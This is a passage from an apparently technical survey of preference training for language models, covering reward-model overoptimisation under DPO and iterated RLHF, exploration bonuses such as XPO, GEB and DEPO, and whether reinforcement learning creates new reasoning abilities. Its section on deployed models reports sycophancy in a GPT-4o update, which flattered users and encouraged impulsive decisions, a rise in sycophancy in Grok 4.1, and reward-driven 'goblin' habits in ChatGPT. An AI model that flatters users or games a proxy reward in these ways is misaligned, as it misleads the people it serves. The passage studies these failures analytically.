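DPO trains no separate reward model, but it also overoptimises. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO and two related methods, at seven strengths of the KL penalty, to train models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset. As models moved further from the starting model, win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well.

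With a weak penalty, most models performed best after a quarter of the training data and got worse as they trained on the rest. Developers can't easily spot that point from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, how accurately the implicit reward predicted labels had no discernible relation to the win rate. Smaller models relied more on length, the sort of simple feature that stops being useful outside the labelled range. Correcting for length changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

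Barla and colleagues trace the problem to gaps in what the labels cover. DPO has a guarantee only if the labelled responses cover everything that any model in the family might write. Otherwise, DPO can do worse than a policy that the labels cover well. A fixed set of labels will never cover all possible text, so overoptimisation is hard to avoid when training offline. Barla and colleagues propose a form of pessimism as a remedy.

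### Whether fresh labels correct the errors

The obvious reply is to label the new responses. Suppose the reward model overrates a style of answer by 1 unit of reward. It predicts that this style will beat an equally good answer 73% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. About 20 labels on such pairs are enough to reveal this gap. The developer couldn't have known in advance which style to check, but after a round of training the language model produces it constantly. An advocate of exploration could add that it is better to try unfamiliar styles early, while raters can still correct the reward model, than to discover them after release.

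Gao and colleagues worked out what repeated rounds should achieve if their formula held. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a newly trained reward model each time, then

gold score = d × (a − b × log(d/k))

This adds up the gains from k identical rounds, so the peak is k times as far away and k times as high as in a single round. Four rounds would quadruple the maximum improvement, and further rounds would keep adding to it. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail once the rounds became small enough.

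Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment with small models over four rounds. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled new responses to 1,000 instructions. They then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and used reinforcement learning to optimise a 410-million-parameter language model.

Fresh labels helped a great deal. After the first round, pushing the KL divergence beyond about 200 drove the gold score below zero. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that divergence if each round restarted from the starting model. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score also narrowed each round.

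Training the reward model on all the labels so far worked best, but by the fourth round that meant four times as many labels as in the first. Some of the benefit must therefore have come from quantity. Wolf and colleagues also tried using only the newest 1,000 labels each time. That still clearly beat a single round, which suggests that recent labels are more useful than the same number of old ones. (They ran this version with four random seeds instead of the usual eight.)

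But the improvement did not keep growing as the formula predicts. For most methods it slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth, whatever the design. The most reliable method also restarted from the original starting model in every round, so distances could not add up across rounds as Gao and colleagues had assumed. When each round continued from the last model, overoptimisation in an early round could ruin the rest of the run, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's responses, which leaves raters no better answer to choose when the model always writes the same bad one.

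That is a serious problem for the hope of ten successive improvements, because each step has to begin where the last one ended. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its result worked better. It gave steady improvement, especially with a larger reward model, though badly overoptimised runs also did not recover under this method. These models are tiny by current standards, and 1,000 labels is fewer than Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Larger models with more labels might not level off so soon.

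### The collapse of online training

Without the affirmative nudge, Asghari and colleagues saw a collapse they call "tanking", even though their reward model was training on new labels after every batch. If this was overoptimisation, even constant relabelling doesn't prevent it, which is a problem for the fresh-label reply.

Two facts suggest an optimisation fault instead. The same simulated rater supplied the labels and graded the model, so a difference between labels and grades can't explain the collapse. The nudge also fixed the collapse by adding a constant to every training signal, which changes only how the language model learns from the reward model's predictions and doesn't correct wrong ones.

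That argument isn't conclusive, because each cause can make the other worse. If faulty updates push the model towards text that no rater has seen, the reward model will probably score that text badly, and its errors will then drive the next updates. Nudging the model to stay on familiar text would prevent both problems. The other two remedies, stopping early and learning more slowly, don't settle the matter either, because they would limit the damage from either cause.

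The reward model's scores would help tell the possible causes apart. If they kept rising while the win rate fell, that would point to overoptimisation, whereas if both fell, training would be failing even by the reward model's standard. Asghari and colleagues plot only the win rate, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Cases from deployed models

Companies with many users can collect fresh labels for years. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, eight of them after launch. It reports sustained gains in user engagement without a loss of quality or safety. The improvement continued for much longer than in Wolf and colleagues' experiment. But fresh labels train a reward model to favour whatever the labels measure, and engagement can rise without quality improving.

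A reward model can predict its labels very accurately and still be a bad target. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. Across ten past updates of the chatbot, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of "Love" reactions from live users. But the paper warns against using this reward model alone, because it mainly captures positive tone.

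OpenAI ran into a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

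The update had done well in automated evaluations, and the few users who tried it early seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released it. This was probably not overoptimisation in Gao and colleagues' sense, because the ratings seem to have reflected real approval. Collecting more of them would therefore have made the problem worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI instead promised to change the training and the model's standing instructions to steer it away from sycophancy.

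Replacing users with models doesn't obviously solve this. In its November 2025 announcement of Grok 4.1, quoted in OODA Loop's *Grok 4.1*, xAI said that it had used advanced reasoning models as reward models for qualities such as style and personality. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) also measures sycophancy. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports that the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. The reward models may have caused the rise, but xAI changed other things as well.

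OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-traced case, in which the company's models started to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often. OpenAI found that a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers with a goblin or gremlin tended to score higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward was based on preference labels, but the mechanism would be the same if it was.

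Very small errors can have effects of this size. Under the exact solution in the first section, with β = 0.02, a rare habit becomes 175% more common if the reward model overrates it by only about 0.02. No rater comparing two answers would notice a difference that small, and an ordinary test of the reward model's accuracy would not detect it.

The habit also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained two thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. But as these mentions became more common under the Nerdy setting during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. By then, GPT-5.5 was already being trained on example answers from earlier models,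 which included many mentions of goblins. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool to keep them out.

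## Whether exploration methods produce unfamiliar responses

Li and colleagues argued at ICLR in 2026 that the usual theoretical form of the exploration bonus has no effect on the model when training uses a KL penalty. They dispute an assumption that both sides of the argument tend to share, that a bonus makes a model write things it would otherwise not have written. Even the worry about reward-model errors depends on this assumption, since those errors are most likely on unfamiliar responses.

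### A bonus that changes nothing

The natural way to turn optimism into a training objective is to fit the rewards by minimising

label loss − κ × (highest value that the training objective can reach)

where κ sets the strength of the bonus. For a single prompt, the highest reachable value is β log Z, as the second section showed.

Preference labels determine only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices and the best policy unchanged, but raises the highest reachable value by 10. Training can therefore make the bonus arbitrarily large by raising all the rewards together, without changing what the model writes.

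DPO takes away this freedom, but that doesn't rescue the bonus. It reads the reward off the policy as β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) and leaves out the constant. The highest reachable value is then

β log Σ π₀(y) × (π(y)/π₀(y)) = β log Σ π(y) = β log 1 = 0

The bonus is zero for every model, so the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. Li and colleagues included this bonus as a baseline in their experiments, and its scores were identical to plain DPO's. The match illustrates the algebra but adds no evidence, since both runs minimise the same loss.

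The bonus can do harm when used with other penalties. One is the forward KL divergence, which averages over the starting model's responses instead of the new model's. With this penalty, the bonus becomes, apart from constants, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the starting model's responses. This average is highest when the two models are identical, so the bonus pulls the new model back toward the starting model instead of encouraging exploration as intended. Li and colleagues tested the bonus on two language models, using this penalty and the Hellinger distance separately. It lowered the win rate in three of the four cases, by about 1 to 4 points.

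### Whether the argument reaches XPO

XPO uses a different bonus. Its extra term lowers the log-probability of responses that the starting model supplied. Averaging the formula for the best policy over those responses shows what this amounts to:

−β × average of log(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀)) = β log Z − average reward of the starting model's responses

XPO therefore favours models that imply a large lead over the starting model, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change that lead. The two-response example from the second section shows the difference at β = 0.02.

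| | Rewards of 1 and ½ | Rewards of 11 and 10½ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rater chooses A | 62% | 62% |
| Highest reachable value | 0.875 | 10.875 |
| Starting model's average reward | 0.501 | 10.501 |
| Lead | 0.374 | 0.374 |

XPO's term is also the forward-KL expression above with its sign reversed, so it pushes the model away from the starting model.

Li and colleagues accept most of this. They write that the bonuses in XPO and a similar method, SELM, work in practice, and they treat both as special cases of their own framework. They still object that XPO's derivation depends on the KL penalty and doesn't extend to other penalties. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) had pointed out the problem of the free constant two years earlier, in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, and removed the constant by requiring the rewards to average zero under a fixed policy. So the criticism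 is right about the formula, but it doesn't show that XPO fails to explore.

### A bonus for rarity

Li and colleagues' replacement is the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB). Its one requirement is that the rarer a response is, the more strongly the bonus should raise its probability. In principle, "rare" means rare among everything the model has sampled so far, but in practice they judge rarity by the response's probability under the starting model.

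They test three versions. With a KL penalty, the simplest subtracts the probability that the new model gives to the starting model's responses. The other two use 1/π and arctanh(1 − π), which also grow as that probability falls. All three explore in the way XPO does, by taking probability away from familiar responses, and differ mainly in how the push changes as a response becomes rarer. (The formulas can't apply literally to long texts. A 300-piece response whose pieces each have a probability of 70% has a total probability of about one in 10⁴⁶, so its effect on the first version would be nil and on the second overwhelming. The code presumably rescales the probabilities.)

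The condition concerns rarity, which is only a rough guide to uncertainty. GEB would favour a kind of response that the starting model rarely wrote, even if raters had already rejected it a thousand times.

The results are also harder to interpret because Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to responses that raters rejected, to avoid making preferred responses less likely. They say this keeps the optimism intact because rejected responses lie in low-probability regions. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it is applied to, so if rejected responses did lie in those regions, it would push the model away from them. Some of the gain may come from lowering the probability of rejected responses more than DPO does. On a Mistral model, the three versions beat DPO by 1.3 to 2.6 points when the bonus covered only rejected responses, and by 1.1 to 1.4 points when it covered all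 responses.

### What the tests of GEB measured

The main experiment ran for three rounds on a Mistral model and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a reward model as the rater. The table shows the share of comparisons on new prompts that the trained model won against its starting model, as judged by the same reward model.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
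| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| Value-incentivised preference optimisation | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

Li and colleagues repeated the comparison between DPO and GEB five times. On average, GEB scored 2 to 3 points higher with Mistral and 1 to 2 points higher with Llama 3. Five of the six differences were statistically significant, so the improvement over passive exploration is probably real, though small.

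The GEB paper tests whether the method leads to unfamiliar responses by measuring how probable its last-round responses were under the starting model. A histogram shows more improbable responses with GEB than with DPO, which is the most direct evidence available that such a bonus encourages exploration. The paper doesn't give the share of rare responses as a number. Improbable responses also aren't always novel, since every extra word lowers a response's probability and a longer answer of a familiar kind will look rarer.

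GEB barely changed the measured variety of responses. The share of distinct four-word sequences in the sampled text was 84.2% with DPO and between 84.2% and 84.5% with GEB. GPT-4's coherence ratings also differed little between the two methods, so the model had not started producing nonsense. These results suggest that the model was writing slightly less typical versions of much the same answers.

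GEB did far better in a toy problem designed to require exploration. A program had to choose among 1,000 options and at first rarely tried the best one. After 5,000 rounds of 32 comparisons each, DPO had settled on an inferior option, while all three versions of GEB had found the best one.

Li and colleagues came closer to testing for new abilities, using mathematics problems. They started with 17,000 problems, removed about 5,000 that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model solved within two attempts, and trained on the rest, using a checker to decide which answers were correct. They then measured pass@16, the share of test problems for which at least one of 16 answers is correct.

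| Method | MATH500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.8 | 57.8 | 23.2 |
| GEB, three versions | 92.8 to 93.0 | 64.6 to 65.8 | 28.2 to 29.5 |

These gains are larger than those on chat, but the training problems were not necessarily very hard for the model. A problem that it solves 30% of the time has a 49% chance of remaining unsolved after two attempts. Every training pair also needed a correct answer, so the model must already have been able to produce one at a feasible rate. Li and colleagues don't report the untrained model's pass@16, so GEB may have taught the model to solve new problems, or it may only have preserved variety that DPO removed.

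### Comparisons that are too easy

A method can reach unfamiliar responses and still learn little about them if it compares them with the wrong responses. The factor exp(2R) in XPO's guarantee, where R is the range of the rewards, reflects this problem. If R is 5, the best response beats the worst 99.3% of the time, which is not unusual when some answers are plainly wrong. The factor is then exp(10), or about 22,000, and the number of labels in the bound grows with the square of the factor, which is about 485 million.

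The cause is that the Bradley-Terry curve flattens when one response is much better than the other. Suppose that one response is 5 units better than its opponent and another is 6 units better. They win 99.3% and 99.8% of their comparisons, and it takes roughly 1,500 labels to tell these rates apart. Against an opponent as good as the first response, they would win 50% and 73%, and about 20 labels would be enough.

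Li and Yan prove that the weakness can actually occur and isn't just the result of a loose bound. In their example, three responses have rewards of 0, R − 2 and R, and the starting model nearly always writes the worst one. If one response in each pair comes from the starting model, as in XPO, both good responses win almost every time and the labels can't show which is better. Li and Yan show that the method can remain short of the best policy for up to exp(R)/2 rounds, provided the good responses are rare enough. That is about 74 rounds at R = 5 and 11,000 at R = 10. The guaranteed failure is mild, a shortfall of 0.01 with a probability of at least 1/64, but the number of rounds it can last grows exponentially with the reward range.

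Taking both responses from the current model, as Cen and colleagues do, can fail more badly. In Li and Yan's other example, the starting model gives each of three responses a probability of one third. One has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. The bonus measures uncertainty relative to a fixed policy that mostly writes the good response. If the first pair doesn't include that response, the rewards of the two bad ones relative to it remain unknown, so the optimistic bonus makes the model favour them and abandon the good response, even though it was common at the start. The model then compares the bad responses with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one, so it keeps favouring them. With a permitted reward range of 1 and β = 0.1, there is at least a 16% chance that the model stays at least ½ short of the best value for about 11,000 rounds.

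### Replacing the opponent as the model improves

SE-POPO, the 2025 fix for the exponential factor, works in stages. In each stage, a procedure called POPO compares the current model's responses with those of a fixed opponent, and its bonus favours models with a high expected win rate against that opponent. The resulting model becomes the opponent in the next stage.

Suppose that the best response is 5 units above what the starting model writes. The first stage can't tell a response 4 units above from the best one, because they win 98% and 99% of the time. But it can find a response at least 1 unit above, and that is enough. Each stage raises the opponent by about a unit, so after about R stages the opponent is good enough for comparisons with it to identify the best response. In the guarantee from *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the number of labels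 grows with R⁷, which is 78,125 at a range of 5, against 485 million for XPO's exp(4R). (Both figures leave out other factors, and the R⁷ bound assumes that win rates are a weighted sum of fixed features.)

The version of SE-POPO tested on a language model is less distinctive. The researchers dropped the part of the bonus that required sampling new responses throughout training, because it was too slow. The remaining term lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, much as XPO's does. It also seems to have encouraged longer responses. On AlpacaEval 2, answers averaged 2,257 characters with DPO, 2,346 with XPO and 2,358 with SE-POPO. The paper explains that lowering probabilities inherently favours longer responses.

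Li and Yan change the opponent every round, comparing a response from the current model with one from the previous model. Their bonus measures uncertainty relative to the current model instead of a fixed one, so the comparisons reduce the same uncertainty that the bonus rewards. They prove that the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds and only polynomially with the reward range. But the proof treats responses as a list of A unrelated options, and the bound contains A², which would make it too large to be useful for text unless the model could generalise between responses.

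Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, rely even more on the opponent. They study preferences that no single reward can describe, such as those of a group of raters who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With passive exploration, the number of labels needed can again grow exponentially with 1/β. To address this, they train a separate explorer to find opponents that expose gaps in what the model has learned. To keep training stable, an extra term in their loss raises the probability of the model's own recent responses, whereas XPO lowers the probability of the starting model's responses. Exploration evidently doesn't require making familiar responses less likely.

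### A bonus built from past comparisons

XPO and GEB infer what is unfamiliar from the starting model alone. A more faithful form of optimism would track which comparisons raters have already made. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, do this by adding an uncertainty bonus directly to each estimated reward. The bonus differs between responses, so raising all the rewards together can't satisfy it. They prove that the total shortfall grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, for KL and a broad family of other penalties. But they acknowledge that computing the bonus requires solving a demanding optimisation problem in every round.

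In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) offer a version called DEPO that takes less compute. DEPO uses the same method as Tuyls and colleagues to turn the starting model's activations for each response into 512 numbers. It calculates the uncertainty of a pair of responses as the square root of SpannerSampling's novelty score, so uncertainty is large when few earlier pairs differed in the same way.

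The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model to rate responses. In another experiment, on programming problems, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and marked whichever program passed more tests as the preferred one. The LiveCodeBench columns give the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Method | Win rate, same rater | AlpacaEval 2 | LiveCodeBench, easy | Medium | Hard |
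|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.5 | 36.1 | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| XPO | 72.9 | 38.2 | 58.4 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| POPO | 73.2 | 40.1 | 58.2 | 15.0 | 9.2 |
| DEPO | 74.1 | 41.6 | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

DEPO leads in every column, but only by a little on the hard programming problems, where new abilities would matter most. The win rates vary by about half a point either way, and the differences in win rate among the first three methods are no larger than this variation.

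It isn't clear that the uncertainty measure produced the lead. The training formula adds a pair's uncertainty inside the curve σ, as a number that doesn't depend on the model's weights. The uncertainty can therefore only change the slope of the curve, which determines how hard training pushes on that response. Adding a number b changes the slope by a factor of at most exp(b). Zhang and colleagues scaled b to about 0.02 for a typical pair, which changes the push by at most about 2%. The weight of the whole bonus matters more, since doubling it lowered the win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, about the same as DPO's.

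The group also found that exploration modestly broadened the range of the labelled pairs. The ten most common directions accounted for 69% of the variation between paired responses with DPO, 62% with XPO and POPO, and 59% with DEPO. A second measure in the same table, the effective number of directions as a share of the total, rises from 73% to 81%. These last two figures can't be right as defined, because if ten of 512 directions hold 59% of the variation, the effective number is at most about 6% of the total.

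DEPO doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the size of the rewards either. Its guarantee improves when the pairs are varied, but the improved term still contains an exponential factor.

### Why preference training narrows what a model writes

Preference training tends to make a model's responses more alike, and exploration has to work against this. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the tendency to the goal of maximising reward. If only reward counts, it is optimal to give all the probability to one top-scoring response, even when others score equally well.

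The KL penalty softens this, but a small β still leaves second-best answers with little probability. If two answers are equally likely at first and the reward model scores one of them 0.1 higher, meaning that raters would choose it 52.5% of the time, that answer ends up with 99.3% of their combined probability at β = 0.02.

Lanchantin and colleagues found in a simple task that training changed the proportions of answers with equal rewards, although the exact solution should preserve them. They asked an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to invent a person, giving a first name, a city of birth and an occupation in a set format. Every correctly formatted answer earned a reward of 1, whatever its content, and every other answer earned 0. They then sampled 10,000 answers and counted the different values as a share of the valid answers.

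| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 45.5% |
| Offline DPO | 23.0% | 10.4% | 27.9% | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 100.0% |
| Online DivPO | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 99.8% |

Shares like these fall automatically as the number of valid answers rises, because repeats accumulate. But online DPO also reduced the absolute number of different values, from about 1,100 per attribute to about 850, while producing more than twice as many valid answers. The large commercial models of the time were no better; GPT-4o, for example, produced 38 different occupations in 10,000 attempts.

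Online training narrowed the responses more than offline training did. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that when a model's responses become less varied, its next training data does too. Chance can start this narrowing. If a name happens to appear often among the chosen answers, the model produces it more, so it appears more often in the next batch. A rare name that misses a few batches may disappear. Passive exploration gets new responses only from the model's own randomness, which disappears as training proceeds.

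### Training for variety directly

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which produced the last row of the table, changes only which responses the model learns from. For each prompt, the model generates a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. DivPO picks the most unusual response from those near the top of the score range as the chosen one, and the most ordinary response from those near the bottom as the rejected one. Standard DPO then trains the model on that pair.

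A response can count as "unusual" because the model gives it a low probability, because it contains words rarely found in the rest of the pool, or because another language model labels it the most distinctive. A threshold sets how far a response's score may fall below the top score. With a threshold of 0%, the method is the same as training on the best and worst responses.

On the persona task, DivPO based on word frequency raised the average share of different values to 54.1%, compared with 8.5% for online DPO. The paper's headline figure of 45.6% more diversity is the difference in percentage points, and the relative increase is more than sixfold. The task was easy for DivPO because varying the names doesn't reduce quality. For story writing, where quality does vary, Lanchantin and colleagues report an 81% increase in diversity with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

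DivPO improves on GEB by favoring unusual responses that are also good. But "good" here means that the existing reward model scores them highly, and the method collects no new labels. An unusual answer that the reward model underrates never enters the top-scoring group, and one it overrates is particularly likely to be chosen.

Soft Preference Learning, a method from 2025, changes the penalty instead. The KL divergence combines two costs, one for writing text that the starting model finds improbable and one for having little variety. Giving them separate strengths, β for the first and α for the second, leads to the optimum

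π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

When α equals β, this is the usual solution. When α is larger, the probabilities are more even. For example, if two equally good answers start at 90% and 10%, the usual solution keeps them there, while setting α to twice β moves them to 75% and 25%. Doubling α also weakens the effect of reward. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward advantage of 0.1, then at β = 0.02 it becomes 12 times as likely as the other, instead of 148 times under the usual solution.

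The formula is the usual solution raised to the power β/α and rescaled, which amounts to sampling whole responses at a higher temperature. It therefore makes rare responses more common, both good and bad. This adds variety but does not favour the responses on which raters' feedback would teach the model most.

### When variety teaches nothing

Comparing two different responses can be useless for two reasons. Raters may have no reason to prefer either one, as when the responses differ only in the name of an invented person, and any number of labels on such pairs would not change the model. Or the result may be predictable, as when a trained model's response is compared with one from the same model before training.

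Two experiments show that a model learns less from pairs when it is easy to predict which response will win. In the SE-POPO paper, the researchers ran iterative DPO with one response in each pair from the starting model, which keeps the pairs varied. The trained model's win rate over the starting model reached 87% after two rounds and 89% after three, but its rewards barely changed between those rounds. When both responses came from the current model, the rewards kept improving. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with DEPO. After three rounds, training on pairs from the current model gave an average reward of 0.21, compared with −2.63 for pairs that included the starting model, although the win rates were nearly the same at 92.5% and 91.7%.

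XPO's guarantee relies on the starting model's responses as a fixed standard, which creates a difficulty. If one response in each pair always comes from the starting model, the labels soon stop distinguishing good responses from better ones. But two responses from the current model may be too alike for the labels to reveal a fault they share. The most informative comparison is with a response of similar quality that differs in a way raters have not yet judged. Infomax selects comparisons whose outcome is still uncertain but, as the third section showed, it can use labels on pairs of poor responses. The bonuses in this section mostly make familiar responses less likely, and what replaces them depends on how the model generalises.

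## Whether reinforcement learning reaches answers the starting model could not

A model may score higher on a preference test because it has gained a new ability, because it more reliably gives good answers it could already produce, or because the judge likes its style. The test can't cleanly separate these causes. Tasks with verifiable rewards make this easier, because a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution, or runs code against unit tests. These checks are nearly exact, and researchers can use them to see whether the starting model ever solves the same problem.

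### Counting what a model can reach

The usual measure is pass@k, which extends the previous section's pass@16 to any number of attempts, k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An answer with a probability of 1% therefore appears in about 63% of sets of 100 samples, and in nearly every set of 1,000.

Suppose a test has two problems. The starting model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time but never solves the harder one.

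| Attempts per problem, k | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| 10 | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 82% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better for someone who wants a single answer, yet it can solve only half as many problems.

A model that fails every one of k attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it, even when k is large. For example, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row.

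### The finding that starting models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with versions that other groups had trained on mathematics problems. The trained models did much better on a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts on all six mathematics benchmarks. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

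The group also trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above their average. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
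| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The single-attempt score on new problems nearly tripled, but the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by 5 points. The lack of any gain at 256 attempts is better established than the loss, because when the group compared six training algorithms on the new problems, all of them came within about 2 points of the starting model at 256 attempts, three of them slightly above it.

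One reply is that training needs to run longer. Tuyls and colleagues list prolonged reinforcement learning among the techniques known to improve reasoning, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take a model beyond what it could do at the start. Their own run trends in the wrong direction, but it is a poor test because its 450 steps, at 128 problems each, went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. Longer training on more varied problems might give a different result.

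### What would count as new

Yue and colleagues count an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that the starting model can't solve in a large but practical number of attempts. They accept that even random text would contain every correct answer given an astronomical number of attempts. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a trained seven-billion-parameter model solved 19, and its starting model solved those 19 and four more. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model missed one of those.

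They also found that, on two AIME problems, the starting model gave a high probability to the text that the trained model wrote, so the trained model's reasoning was already typical of its starting model. By contrast, a model that had learned from a stronger model's worked answers solved more problems than its starting model at every k. They conclude that learning from a stronger model can expand what a model can solve, while current reinforcement learning does not.

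The AIME counts are weaker evidence than they look, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would get about 19 of the 30 right on average. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that looked guessable, and the curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind the rarest correct answers and judged that the starting model had a valid derivation for five of six hard problems, leaving out one ambiguous case.

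However, one of the paper's two examples of correct reasoning contains two arithmetic mistakes. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then writes 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel when it subtracts one number from the other, so it still gets the right answer, 73. The programming results avoid most of this difficulty, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

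The exact solution in the first section only reweights the starting model's responses, yet it can make a one-in-a-million response nearly certain. A thousand attempts by the starting model would almost never produce that response, so it would count as new under Yue and colleagues' test. The common summary of the finding, that "reinforcement learning only reweights what the model can already do", therefore leaves open the more useful question of how rare an answer can be before training fails to make it common.

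### Combining skills the model already has

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspect that new abilities often don't show up on the usual benchmarks. If the starting model can already solve most of the problems in enough attempts, it has little need to learn anything else in training, and averaging scores over easy and hard problems obscures progress on the hard ones. They define a new skill as a strategy for solving previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining existing abilities, so a skill can be new even if all its components are old.

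To control what the model knew, they invented 25 functions that alter a string of text, by reordering its characters for example, and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". Training had two stages:

1. An eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model learned what each function does from worked examples, until it could apply the function from its name alone.
2. The model practised on some of the functions and was rewarded only for a correct final string. The researchers kept the other functions for testing.

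The table compares three versions of the second stage, all tested on combinations of the functions that the researchers had kept back.

| Second stage | Two functions in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitating the model's own correct answers on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

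Practice on pairs also raised accuracy on chains of four functions from about 1% to 15%. Some of the skill carried over to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, provided the model had already learned the game's basic operations.

These accuracies don't by themselves show that the model learned to reach answers the starting model could not. On chains of three, the starting model's accuracy was about 5%, and an answer with a 5% chance appears at least once in more than 99% of sets of 100 samples. The more relevant result is that pass@k rose substantially on difficult problems where the starting model's pass@k was close to zero.

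The experiment gives some support to the hope of successive improvements described in the second section. During training, the model solved two-function problems often enough to earn rewards, and never had to find a solution to a three-function problem by chance. What it learned from the two-function problems made solutions to harder problems common. Lower bounds based on a single isolated response do not account for this kind of generalisation.

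Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, come closest to meeting Yue and colleagues' standard. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to simplify Boolean circuits. In 16 attempts, the trained model could reach valid shortened solutions that its starting model rarely produced in 1,024. They traced how this happened in a smaller model whose entire training they controlled. Reinforcement learning first made the basic steps reliable, then merged sequences of them into single steps that the model reused. Training by imitating correct answers led to just as much exploration but produced many invalid shortcuts. They therefore attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to selectivity rather than the amount of exploration, which suggests that a bonus for novelty may not be enough.

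### Where combining skills fails

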